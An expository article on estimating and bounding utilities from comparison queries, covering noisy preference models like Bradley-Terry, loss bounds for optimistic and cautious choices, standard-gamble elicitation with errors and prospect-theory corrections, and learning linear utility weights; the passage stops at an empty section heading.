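# Bounding utilities from comparison queries, and when upper estimates remain valid

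## What comparisons reveal about utility, and what a bound is for

Utility is a number that represents how much someone prefers an outcome to its alternatives. Decision theorists use utilities to rank actions whose results are uncertain. They multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and call the total the expected utility of the action:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

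The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Following it requires numbers for u, which people can rarely supply. Hardly anyone could say that a quiet evening at home is worth 7.3 to them, but most could say whether they would prefer it to dinner with friends. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists therefore often work from comparison queries, which are questions about which of two options, lotteries or bundles someone prefers. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) mentions kidney exchange, recommendation systems and the training of large language models among the areas where people already fit utility functions to such answers.

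The oracle is the person or system that answers the queries. Any analysis must make an assumption about the oracle's mistakes. These assumptions range from no mistakes to a consistent bias in one direction.

Answers to comparison queries rule out some values for a utility but seldom determine it exactly. An upper estimate is a number computed from the answers and meant to be at or above the true utility. A lower estimate is meant to be at or below it, and the gap between the two is the width. Either estimate is valid if the true utility actually satisfies the intended bound. Some methods guarantee validity with certainty, others only with a stated probability.

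### Sure options: the order and nothing else

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She can end up dry with her hands free, dry but carrying the umbrella, or wet. The chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose her utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Now suppose the utilities are 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

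Both sets of numbers put the outcomes in the same order, so even if the walker correctly answers every question of the form "would you rather be wet, or dry with an umbrella to carry?", her answers won't show which set is hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a utility function can represent her preferences over a finite set of options whenever those preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A). Any other function that puts the options in the same order represents those preferences equally well.

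A decision-maker choosing among sure options needs only her preference order, which can be found by asking her about enough pairs. When outcomes depend on chance, the order is no longer enough.

Comparisons can reveal more about utility when the options share parts. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which an option is a stretch of behaviour and its utility is a discounted sum of the rewards collected along the way. Different stretches share steps, so a complete, error-free ordering of them carries some information about sums. In some tasks, the ordering determines the rewards of all possible steps up to one positive multiplier, while in others it determines them only up to an order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero.

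### Lotteries: everything except the zero and the unit

One can learn how far apart the outcomes are by offering the walker a choice between carrying the umbrella for sure and a lottery that has probability p of leaving her dry with free hands and otherwise leaves her wet. Her indifference point is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two. If she evaluates lotteries by expected utility, and if wet has utility 0 and dry with free hands has utility 1, then the lottery is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so her indifference point is the utility of carrying the umbrella.

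With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, carrying the umbrella is halfway up the scale, at 0.5. With 8, 4 and 2, it is at (4 − 2)/(8 − 2), or one third. Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery of this form with p = 0.4, so carrying it is better in the first case, where 0.5 is above 0.4, and leaving it is better in the second, where one third is below 0.4.

Nobody has to find the indifference point exactly. Suppose she prefers the umbrella to the lottery at p = 0.45, and prefers the lottery at p = 0.6. Then the utility of carrying the umbrella is between 0.45 and 0.6. She should take the umbrella wherever its utility falls in that range, because even the lower bound exceeds 0.4. Bounds are useful because a decision often depends only on whether a utility is above or below some threshold, and an interval that doesn't contain the threshold is enough to determine that.

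The values 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale were a convention. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no preference between lotteries. Skalse and colleagues extend this classical result to sequential tasks, where preferences between lotteries over whole courses of behaviour determine the total reward up to the same two changes. An anchor is an option whose utility someone knows or sets by convention, so that differences in utility can be converted into levels. The lottery scale needs two anchors, here "wet" and "dry with free hands". Two people who give identical answers may still have different scales, since one may dread rain and the other barely mind it.

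### Noisy answers: differences without a level

Real people contradict themselves, and they do so more often when the options are close. This turns out to help. Suppose the probability that the oracle prefers x to y depends only on the difference between their utilities:

P(x over y) = σ(u(x) − u(y)).

The function σ, called the link function, increases with the difference. One can ask the same question many times, estimate the probability from the frequency of answers, and invert σ to recover the difference.

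The most common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which σ is the logistic function:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))).

Two options of equal utility then each win half the time. An option that is better by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 wins about 88% of the time. If an option wins with probability P, its utility advantage is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), so a walker who picks one outcome over another in 73 of 100 trials has revealed a difference of about 1.

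Ge and colleagues place this model in a wider family. Each time the oracle considers an option, a random term is added to its utility, and the oracle reports the option with the higher total. If the difference between the two random terms follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. If the difference is Gaussian, the result is Thurstone-Mosteller, the other widely used model. Without the random terms, the link function becomes a step function, and the better option always wins, however small its advantage.

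That last case explains why, as Skalse and colleagues prove, comparisons with logistic noise narrow down the possible rewards more than error-free comparisons of the same stretches of behaviour. How often a noisy oracle errs reveals the size of a difference, while an oracle that never errs reveals only the order.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and noise of exactly the right shape, and Skalse and colleagues stress that it depends heavily on both. The shape matters because it determines how choice frequencies translate into utility differences. Suppose an option beats a second one 73% of the time and a third one 99% of the time. Its utility lead over the third is about 4.6 times its lead over the second under a logistic link, but about 3.8 times under a Gaussian link. Even with the logistic link, the analyst has to know how noisy the oracle is. Skalse and colleagues multiply the utilities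 in the formula by a factor β, and if β is unknown, the answers determine only β × u, so the unit of utility is again undetermined.

How precisely the frequencies translate into utility differences depends on the slope of the link function. The slope bound, κ, is the smallest slope over all the utility differences that could arise. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, write it as α. An error of δ in the estimated probability causes an error of at most δ/κ in the difference, so long as the differences stay in that range. The logistic function has slope 1/4 at a tie and only about 0.018 at a difference of 4. An error of one percentage point therefore shifts the inferred difference by about 0.04 near a tie, but by roughly half a unit when one option is that far ahead. Wang and colleagues also show that if the link function is unknown, or its slope has no positive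 lower bound, the best decision can remain undetermined no matter how many comparisons are answered.

Even with a known link function and a steep slope, comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of utility, because adding 100 to every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each new trajectory (a recorded course of behaviour) with one fixed anchor trajectory, so that all the estimates are relative to the same thing. This is enough for picking the best option from a list, since the loss from a bad pick is a difference in utility. Deciding whether any option on the list is worth a fee also requires placing the fee on the same scale.

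### From answers to upper and lower estimates

One general way to get estimates from noisy answers is to keep a confidence set, which is a set of utility functions still compatible with the answers, built to contain the true function with a stated probability. An option's upper estimate is the highest value that any function in the set assigns to it, and its lower estimate is the lowest. If the true function is in the set, all the estimates are valid at once. If it isn't, because of bad luck or a wrong assumption about the oracle, some estimates may fail, and there may be no way to tell from the numbers alone.

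Whether a failure matters depends on where it happens and on how the decision maker uses the estimates. She might choose optimistically, by picking the option with the highest upper estimate, or cautiously, by picking the one with the highest lower estimate. Or she might ignore the interval and use a single best guess. Her decision loss is the true utility of the best available option minus that of the option she picks. Regret is the sum of these losses over many rounds.

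### How much each way of choosing can lose

All of these are cases of giving each option a score and picking the highest score. Let b be the best option, c the option she chooses, and v the score. Adding and subtracting the scores of b and c gives

u(b) − u(c) = [u(b) − v(b)] + [v(b) − v(c)] + [v(c) − u(c)].

Since c has the highest score, v(b) − v(c) is zero or negative, and dropping it leaves

u(b) − u(c) ≤ [u(b) − v(b)] + [v(c) − u(c)].

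So the loss is at most the amount by which the score understates the best option, plus the amount by which it overstates the chosen one. Russo and Van Roy (2013) use this split to analyse optimistic choices in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove a version for sequences of decisions in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. Their version has one sum of errors along the path the decision maker follows, another along the best path, and a third term for failing to maximise the score.

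Suppose the score is a best guess at each option's utility, and every guess is within ε of the true value, where the tolerance ε is the largest error the procedure allows. The score understates b by at most ε and overstates c by at most ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. No smaller bound holds in general. If the true utilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the tolerance is 0.1, both guesses can be 0.5, and breaking the tie the wrong way loses 0.2. The 2ε bound already accounts for the tendency of the option with the highest guess to be one whose guess is too high.

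The optimistic choice uses the upper estimate, U, as its score. If U is valid at the best option, b, then u(b) − U(b) is zero or negative, so the loss is at most U(c) − u(c), the amount by which U overstates the utility of the chosen option, c. The bound requires validity only at b, which implies validity at c because U(c) ≥ U(b) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c).

The cautious choice uses the lower estimate, L, as its score. If L is valid at the chosen option c, then L(c) − u(c) is zero or negative, and the loss is at most u(b) − L(b), the amount by which L understates the best option b. Validity at c again implies validity at b, because L(b) ≤ L(c) ≤ u(c) ≤ u(b).

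The condition for a cautious decision maker is easier to check because she knows which option she has chosen. She can put extra effort into checking that option's lower estimate, although she has to repeat the check if the extra effort changes her choice. An optimistic decision maker does not know which option is best, so in practice she needs upper estimates that are valid everywhere, or nearly everywhere.

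If the upper estimate of the best option is too low by η, then u(b) − U(b) equals η instead of being zero or negative, and the bound becomes U(c) − u(c) + η. Similarly, if the lower estimate of the chosen option is too high by η, the bound for the cautious choice increases by η. The damage is proportional to the error, so small errors do little harm.

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and M, and the upper estimates are valid only with some probability. Russo and Van Roy bound the expected loss by the expected overstatement at the chosen option plus M times the probability that the upper estimate fails at the best option. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the chance of failure is 5%, failures add at most 0.05 to the expected loss.

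The decision maker can't compute the bound U(c) − u(c), because she doesn't know u(c), the true utility of the chosen option. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) solves this in the usual way, by also requiring a valid lower estimate L(c). The loss is then at most U(c) − L(c), the width at c, which she can compute from her own estimates.

### Three options

Suppose the answers so far place the utility of option X in [0.2, 0.9], Y in [0.6, 0.7] and Z in [0.5, 0.65]. The midpoints are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.575. If we use them as best guesses, the tolerance is 0.35, half the width of X's interval. The last two columns of the table assume that all three intervals are valid.

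| Way of choosing | What must be valid, and where | Bound on the loss | Pick | Largest value of the bound | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest best guess | The guess within ε, at the best and the chosen option | 2ε | Y | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Optimistic | The upper estimate, at the best option | U(c) − u(c) | X | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | The lower estimate, at the chosen option | u(b) − L(b) | Y | 0.7 | 0.3 |

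The bound is 0.7 in every row because X's utility is so poorly known. By this bound, the optimistic decision maker could lose up to 0.7 because she picked X, which may be worth only 0.2, while the cautious one could lose as much because she passed over X, which may be worth 0.9.

The largest possible losses are smaller than the bounds, which ignore the other options' intervals. If X is worth only 0.2, the best alternative is worth at most 0.7, so the optimistic choice loses at most 0.5. If X is worth 0.9, the cautious choice, Y, is still worth at least 0.6, so it loses at most 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. In general, when all the intervals are valid, a cautious decision maker loses at most the highest upper estimate minus the highest lower estimate, whichever option is best.

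Which pick is better depends on what X is worth. If X is worth 0.9, the optimistic pick loses nothing and the cautious pick loses between 0.2 and 0.3. If X is worth 0.2, the optimistic pick loses between 0.4 and 0.5, while the cautious pick loses at most 0.05, which happens only if Z is worth 0.65 and Y is worth 0.6.

Now suppose X is worth 0.9, but a flaw in the method puts its upper estimate too low, at 0.69, so η is 0.21. The optimistic pick switches to Y, whose upper estimate is 0.7. If Y is worth exactly 0.7, its upper estimate is exact, so the bound would be zero without the η term. The actual loss is 0.2, just inside the corrected bound of 0.21. A similar flaw in Z's upper estimate would have caused no loss, because Z was neither the best option nor the chosen one.

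The example doesn't say whether she will choose again. An optimist who picks X and observes how it turns out will soon have a narrower interval for X, and Russo and Van Roy emphasize that the bound for the optimistic choice depends on uncertainty about the option she is about to try. If no further information is coming, this argument for trying X no longer applies. The cautious choice then has a different advantage, because its bound depends on how well the existing answers cover the best option, not on how badly they cover the rest. Caution still isn't the only defensible rule for fixed data. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) compares optimistic, neutral and cautious scores in that setting and finds that, with suitably sized adjustments, all of them come within a logarithmic factor of the smallest achievable worst-case loss, so preferring the cautious choice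 there requires a reason other than worst-case loss.

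## Asking one person to choose between an outcome and a lottery

The walker who compares carrying an umbrella with a gamble on staying dry is answering a question that health economists call a standard gamble. The method rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944: anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy a few axioms prefers the lottery with the highest expected utility. They also pointed out that an experimenter could use this result to measure utility, as Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. In medical applications, the best outcome is usually full health, the worst is death, and the outcome of interest is some illness in between.

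As on the walker's scale, the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise has utility p. If the respondent prefers an outcome x to this lottery, p is a lower estimate of u(x), and if she prefers the lottery, p is an upper estimate.

The analyst can start with p = 0.5 and then always ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval. Each answer halves the width, so n answers leave a width of 2^−n. Seven answers leave 1/128, or about 0.008. No other way of choosing the questions can guarantee a narrower interval, because n two-way answers have at most 2^n possible combinations, and if 2^n intervals cover the whole scale, at least one must be at least 2^−n wide. The same halving can locate the point at which an opponent in a game switches from one action to another.

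### Errors near indifference

All this assumes that the respondent never errs. Suppose instead that she may give either answer when |u(x) − p| is below a tolerance τ, but answers correctly otherwise. If [a, b] is the interval left after the last question, then [a − τ, b + τ] contains u(x).

The proof starts with the lower endpoint, a. If a is 0, it is a valid lower estimate whatever she answered. Otherwise, a is the probability in some question where she took x. If that answer was correct, u(x) ≥ a. If it was wrong, the probability must have been within τ of her utility, so u(x) > a − τ. In every case a − τ is a valid lower estimate, and the same argument shows that b + τ is a valid upper estimate. The argument uses only the two answers that set the final endpoints, so u(x) stays within the widened interval even if she made mistakes in other answers.

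Take u(x) = 0.62 and τ = 0.05. She has to answer the first two questions correctly, since their lottery probabilities are both more than 0.05 away from 0.62, but she gets the third one wrong.

| Lottery's p | Distance from u(x) | Her choice | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | x | [0.5, 1] |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | lottery | [0.5, 0.75] |
| 0.625 | 0.005 | x (wrong) | [0.625, 0.75] |
| 0.6875 | 0.0675 | lottery | [0.625, 0.6875] |

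The final interval misses the true value, 0.62, by 0.005. More questions won't fix this, because bisection never returns to a half it has discarded, and further correct answers would only lower the upper estimate towards 0.625. Widening the interval by 0.05 on each side gives [0.575, 0.7375], which contains 0.62.

The widened interval has width 2^−n + 2τ, which is 0.1625 after four questions and 0.108 after seven, and no number of questions will bring it below 0.1. The 2τ limit applies to any method of choosing questions, not just bisection. If a respondent's true utility is anywhere within τ of some number m, the rules allow her to answer every question as if it were m. Her answers could therefore be the same for every utility in that range, so any interval that is sure to be valid must cover the whole range and be at least 2τ wide.

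How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose an adviser chooses for her between x and a lottery with a known probability q of the best outcome, and treats the midpoint of the interval, about 0.656, as the utility of x. If q is 0.65, he picks x, and her expected utility is 0.03 lower than it would have been with the lottery. Her loss can never exceed half the width of the widened interval, or about 0.081 here, and it is zero if q lies outside that interval.

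### Random errors and repetition

Under the tolerance model, she can err any number of times near indifference but never elsewhere. Real respondents also make mistakes on questions that should be easy for them. Suppose instead that each answer is correct with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The analyst can then ask each question r times and use the majority answer.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, bounds the chance that the majority is wrong. If r independent answers are each correct with probability 0.7, the chance that the fraction of correct answers falls short of 0.7 by t or more is at most exp(−2rt²). A majority can be wrong only if the fraction is 0.5 or less, so t = 0.2 and the chance is at most exp(−0.08r). The chance that at least one of seven majorities is wrong is no more than seven times that. To keep it at 5%, the analyst needs

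7 × exp(−0.08r) ≤ 0.05, or r ≥ ln(140)/0.08 ≈ 61.8.

So 62 repetitions per question are enough, for a total of 434 answers. In general, r ≥ ln(n/δ)/(2g²) repetitions per question are enough for n questions, an accuracy of 1/2 + g and an overall risk of δ. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and an exact binomial calculation lowers the number of repetitions per question to 35.

Because g² is in the denominator, the required number of repetitions rises steeply as the respondent's accuracy approaches one half. It is 62 at an accuracy of 70% and about 24,700 at 51%, and at exact indifference no number is enough. Bisection leads to such questions because, as long as the earlier majorities were right, the k-th question is within 2^−k of u(x). If the respondent's accuracy exceeds one half by an amount proportional to this distance, each halving of the distance quadruples the number of repetitions.

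We can avoid this problem by not requiring correct answers near indifference. Suppose she is right at least 70% of the time on every question that is τ or more away from u(x). If we ask each question 62 times and take the majority answer, the majorities on all of these questions are correct with probability at least 95%. Widening the final interval by τ at each end allows for errors on the remaining questions. The resulting estimates are valid with probability at least 95% and are 2^−7 + 2τ apart.

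Independence is harder to arrange, because someone who hears the same question 62 times will remember what she said, and her later answers may repeat her first mistake.

### Searching with noisy answers

Repeating each question until its answer is nearly certain is also wasteful, since an analyst who could reverse an early mistake wouldn't need to be so sure of each step. In *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) divide the scale into equal cells and give each cell a weight, which works like a probability that the true value is there. They always ask the next question at one edge of the cell where the accumulated weight passes one half. The answer raises the weight of the cells on the side it favours and lowers the weight of the others, but never to zero. A wrong answer therefore misdirects the search only until later answers outweigh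 it.

If there are m cells and each answer is wrong with probability e, then after N answers the chance that the true cell doesn't hold most of the weight is at most (m − 1) × (1/2 + √(e(1 − e)))^N. For 128 cells and e = 0.3, this bound falls below 5% at N = 184. Repeated bisection takes 434 answers to reach the same level using Hoeffding's bound, or 245 using the exact calculation.

That comparison assumes that she is right 70% of the time even on questions right next to her indifference point. *Noisy Binary Search and Its Applications*, by Karp and Kleinberg (2007), drops this assumption. In their problem, a row of coins has unknown chances of heads that increase along the row, and the task is to find where those chances cross a target such as one half. Here each coin is a lottery with a different p, and heads means that the respondent takes the lottery. Karp and Kleinberg look for a place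 in the row where the chance of heads is within ε of the target, which takes on the order of log(m)/ε² tosses for m coins. The tolerance ε then applies to her choice probability. Dividing it by the slope bound κ gives a tolerance of ε/κ for utility, so the interval is still wide if her choices change only gradually around her indifference point.

### Mosteller and Nogee's dice games

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee also judged indifference by how often a person accepted a gamble, in an early laboratory measurement of utility at Harvard in 1949. Moscati reports that ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen received a dollar at each session and decided whether to accept gambles on poker dice. A player who beat the displayed hand won a stated amount; otherwise, the player lost 5 cents. The experimenters told the players the odds. They varied the prize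 rather than the probability because they thought people understood money better, and looked for the prize at which a player accepted the gamble half the time.

Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of no change at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at −1. If a player is indifferent between playing and not playing when the chance of winning is P, then P × u(prize) − (1 − P) = 0, so u(prize) = (1 − P)/P. For example, a prize that leaves the player indifferent at a one-in-six chance of winning has a utility of 5. Seven different odds gave seven points on each player's utility curve.

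The method worked for 14 of the 15 players. The other, an undergraduate, chose too erratically for any curve to fit. The students tended to be risk-averse and the Guardsmen risk-seeking. When Mosteller and Nogee used the curves to predict choices in more complicated gambles, the predictions were right in general direction but less accurate than they had hoped.

Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's doctoral students, raised a more basic objection in 1953. His experiments indicated that gamblers act on subjective probabilities that differ from the stated odds. If so, each indifference gives one equation with two kinds of unknown, the utilities and the subjective probabilities. Repeating the question doesn't help, because a player who overrates small chances will do so every time.

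### Weighted probabilities

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later put numbers on the distortion in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). According to Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, they asked 25 respondents for the sure amounts they considered equal in value to a large number of gambles, and took the ratio of the sure amount to the prize as the weight that respondents gave to the probability. They summarised the pattern with the function

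w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and found a median γ of 0.61 for gains. At that value, people overweight probabilities below roughly one third and underweight larger ones.

A respondent who weights probabilities in this way values the lottery at w(p) rather than p, so if she is indifferent at p, then u(x) = w(p). Suppose she switches from x to the lottery at p = 0.1. Bisection will report an interval close to 0.1, but w(0.1) is about 0.19, so the upper estimate is too low. If she switches at 0.9, the interval will be close to 0.9, but w(0.9) is about 0.71, so the lower estimate is too high.

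Widening the interval by 0.2 on each side could still restore validity, because the gap between p and w(p) is largest near p = 0.85, where it is just under 0.2. But the result would be at least 0.4 wide. An analyst who knows w can get a much narrower interval by replacing the endpoints a and b with w(a) and w(b). Since w is increasing, the new interval contains u(x), and it is about as narrow as [a, b]. This works only if he has the right w and it is the only distortion.

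Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, found evidence that another factor is involved. In four experiments, they asked each subject two linked questions. In one, subjects were given a lottery and stated the sure amount that was just as good. In the other, they were given a sure amount and stated the probability that made the lottery just as good. Someone who says that $40 is as good as a 50% chance of $100 should answer 50% when asked which chance of $100 is as good as $40. This holds even if she weights probabilities, because both questions compare the same two options and any weight on 50% applies equally to both.

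Asking subjects for probabilities led to systematically higher utilities than asking them for sure amounts, according to the summary in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007). Probability weighting therefore can't fully explain the inconsistency.

### Correcting the answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a correction that also allows for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. The idea is that someone whose task is to adjust the lottery's probability thinks of the sure outcome x as what she already has. Winning is then a gain of 1 − u(x), and losing is a loss of u(x). With separate weighting functions w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses, and a factor λ by which losses count more, she is indifferent when

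w⁺(p) × (1 − u(x)) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(x),

which gives

u(x) = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

Tversky and Kahneman's median values were 0.61 for the gains parameter, 0.69 for the losses parameter and 2.25 for λ. The table shows what a switch at p implies about u(x) under these values.

| She switches at p | Weighting of gains only, u(x) = w⁺(p) | Loss aversion only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
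| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Loss aversion makes the person demand a higher chance of winning before she gives up x, so the uncorrected utility is too high. At p = 0.1 this almost exactly cancels the overweighting of small chances, and the upper estimate that failed under weighting alone is nearly right. At higher p the uncorrected lower estimate is far too high. Under the full model, the standard gamble therefore overstates utility except at very small p, and the uncorrected upper estimates are mostly valid but loose.

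Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker report that their correction removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of question in their experiment. They recommend using the corrected utilities when the analyst cannot resolve the inconsistencies directly with the respondent.

Later tests were less favourable. Oliver asked 30 people about lengths of life, with 40 more years in full health as the best outcome and immediate death as the worst. He measured the utility of 20 years, for example, once in the usual way and once with 10 years replacing death as the bad outcome of the lottery. If the method is consistent, the two results should agree after conversion to the same scale. The uncorrected utilities differed significantly in three of seven such comparisons. The full correction also left three significant differences, correcting for loss aversion alone left one, and correcting for weighting alone, without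 treating x as a reference point, left five. With only 30 respondents, the study could easily have missed some real discrepancies, so the case for correcting for loss aversion alone is tentative, as Oliver says.

Bleichrodt and colleagues then compared five ways of measuring the same utilities, using 65 economics students in Murcia. They asked about two states of ill health, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years, which gave 60 pairwise comparisons between methods. Under expected utility with years of life valued equally, 44 of the 60 comparisons showed significant differences, and the largest gap between median utilities was 0.39. With the 1992 parameter values, 33 did. With parameters fitted to the students' own answers, 15 did, although having more free parameters gives a model an advantage in this kind of test.

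The fitted values also varied widely from one student to another. The middle half of the estimates of λ typically spanned about 1.5, with a median around 2. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants bounds, because a correction based on medians may give a reasonable average for a group but not a valid estimate for one person. Suppose a respondent switches at 0.9, and the analyst knows only that her λ is between 1 and 3. Even with the weighting functions taken as given, her utility could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.81.

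A correction might also make the answers agree with each other without bringing them closer to what people want. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009), in *The predictive validity of prospect theory versus expected utility*, checked this by testing whether corrected utilities predict other choices. The study appears to use the same 65 students, 46 of whom remained in the analysis, so its sample probably isn't independent. The correction lowered the measured utilities by about 0.25. For preferences among five risky treatments, prospect theory with corrected utilities made the best predictions for 48% of the students, and expected utility with uncorrected ones for 13%. For preferences among sequences of good and bad health without risk, the corrected utilities did best for 4% of the students and the uncorrected ones for 17%. These results support using the correction for decisions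 under risk, but not for decisions without risk.

### Comparing two lotteries

Another response is to replace the sure outcome with a second lottery, as McCord and de Neufville (1986) did in *Lottery Equivalents*, because much of the trouble seems to come from the special appeal of certainty. The respondent chooses between a lottery that gives x with probability s and one that gives the best outcome with probability r, with the worst outcome as the alternative in both. Under expected utility she is indifferent when s × u(x) = r, so each choice puts u(x) above or below r/s.

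Bleichrodt and colleagues included this method with s = 0.35. For the milder of their two health states lasting 38 years, the median answer was r = 0.17, which implies a utility of about 0.49, compared with a median of 0.72 from the standard gamble. They found no significant difference between the two methods that compared lotteries with lotteries when they assumed that each additional year of life is worth the same. When they allowed the value of additional years to decline, the two methods disagreed.

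In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) also found that expected utility describes choices accurately away from certainty but fails near certainty for about 40% of subjects. They reject prospect theory's probability weighting as an explanation, which is a reason to prefer new questions over corrections based on w.

The new questions give somewhat less precise estimates. If the respondent may err whenever r is within 0.05 of her indifference point, the analyst has to widen the interval for r by 0.05 on each side. Dividing by s = 0.35 then widens the interval for u(x) by about 0.14 on each side. A larger s reduces this widening, but it also brings x closer to certainty.

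## Learning the weights of a linear utility function

A standard gamble measures the utility of one outcome at a time, so someone choosing among a hundred flats would need a hundred rounds of questions. She needs far fewer if her utility depends on a few known features. Suppose every flat has a score between 0 and 1 for size, light, quiet and closeness to work, and her utility is a weighted sum of the four scores. Then the four weights determine the utility of every flat, including those she was never asked about.

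Ge and colleagues analyse this model. An option x has m features φ₁(x), …, φₘ(x), each between 0 and 1, and its utility is

u(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x),

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. The analyst knows the features but not the weights. If Δ is the list of feature differences between x and y, the utility gap between them is w·Δ, short for w₁Δ₁ + … + wₘΔₘ. An error-free answer reveals whether this gap is positive or negative.

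These questions involve no lotteries, so a respondent who weights probabilities will answer them correctly. The answers can also reveal levels of utility, which comparisons of unrelated sure options can't do. This is possible because the weighted sum has no constant term and the weights must sum to 1, so the utilities can't all be shifted or rescaled. A flat that scores 0 on everything has utility 0 whatever the weights are, and one that scores 1 on everything has utility 1, so these two imaginary flats anchor the scale.

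### Random pairs: predicting the next answer

An analyst might want to predict her answers to new comparisons or to recover the weights. Ge and colleagues measure prediction error as the share of new pairs on which the learned weights give the wrong answer, and recovery error as the distance between the learned and true weights. They also distinguish random pairs, which the analyst can't choose, from pairs he designs.

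When the pairs are random and the answers contain no errors, prediction is easy. The true weights define a hyperplane (a plane, if there are three features) that separates the lists of differences Δ with a positive gap from those with a negative one. Each side is a halfspace, and learning a halfspace from labelled examples is one of the oldest problems in machine learning. The analyst only has to find weights that agree with all the answers so far, which a linear program can do.

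To see how many answers he needs, take a set of weights that is wrong on more than a share s of all pairs. The chance that it agrees with n random answers is at most (1 − s)ⁿ, which is below exp(−sn). If there were only K candidate sets of weights, n = ln(K/δ)/s answers would eliminate all the bad ones with probability at least 1 − δ. There are infinitely many candidates, but n answers can separate them into only a limited number of groups. Learning theory measures this limit by the VC dimension, which is m here, and the required number of answers is of order

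(m ln(1/s) + ln(1/δ)) / s.

For four features and s = δ = 0.05 this is about 300, before a constant factor.

### Random pairs with noisy answers

Now suppose the oracle prefers x to y with probability σ(w·Δ), where the link function σ is continuous at zero. Its answers then approach coin tosses as w·Δ approaches zero. Ge and colleagues show that without restrictions on where the pairs come from, no algorithm can guarantee good predictions from a number of comparisons polynomial in m, 1/s and 1/δ.

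For example, suppose there are two features, and the weights are either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6). In every pair, the first option scores 0.01 higher on the first feature and 0.01 lower on the second. The two options' utilities differ by 0.002, and the weights determine which is better, so an analyst who guesses the wrong weights will mispredict the better option in every pair. With a logistic link, people choose the better option 50.05% of the time. By the Hoeffding calculation used for repeated gambles, it takes about six million answers to find out which option is better with 95% confidence. This number grows without limit as the feature differences shrink.

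But someone who acts on the wrong prediction loses only 0.002. The theorem counts wrong predictions without measuring the loss from each, and it relies on pairs between which she is almost indifferent.

In general, if learned weights ŵ give the wrong prediction for a pair, then ŵ·Δ and w·Δ are on opposite sides of zero, so the true gap can't be larger than the error in the estimated gap. Ge and colleagues also prove that, for maximum likelihood estimates under the Bradley-Terry model and similar ones, the root-mean-square error of the estimated gaps on the sampled pairs is at most a constant times √((m + ln(1/δ))/n), whatever the distribution of pairs. The average utility lost through wrong predictions on those pairs therefore shrinks as answers accumulate, even if the number of wrong predictions does not, which makes the negative result much less serious for a decision maker than it sounds.

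To predict answers correctly, one has to assume that near-ties are rare. Ge and colleagues recover efficient learning under two conditions. First, the pairs must come from a "well-behaved" distribution, which roughly means that they don't concentrate near any hyperplane and that extreme values are rare. Second, the inverse of the link function must have a polynomial bound, so that a nearly random answer implies a small utility gap. Both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller noise meet the second condition. Under a logistic link, for example, the better option wins less than 51% of the time only if the gap is below about 0.04. If few pairs have gaps that small, few answers are nearly random, and an existing algorithm for noisy halfspaces applies. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, likewise find that a Bradley-Terry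 model learns faster from pairs with larger gaps, and that learning also depends on how well the comparisons connect the options.

### Random pairs may never reveal the weights

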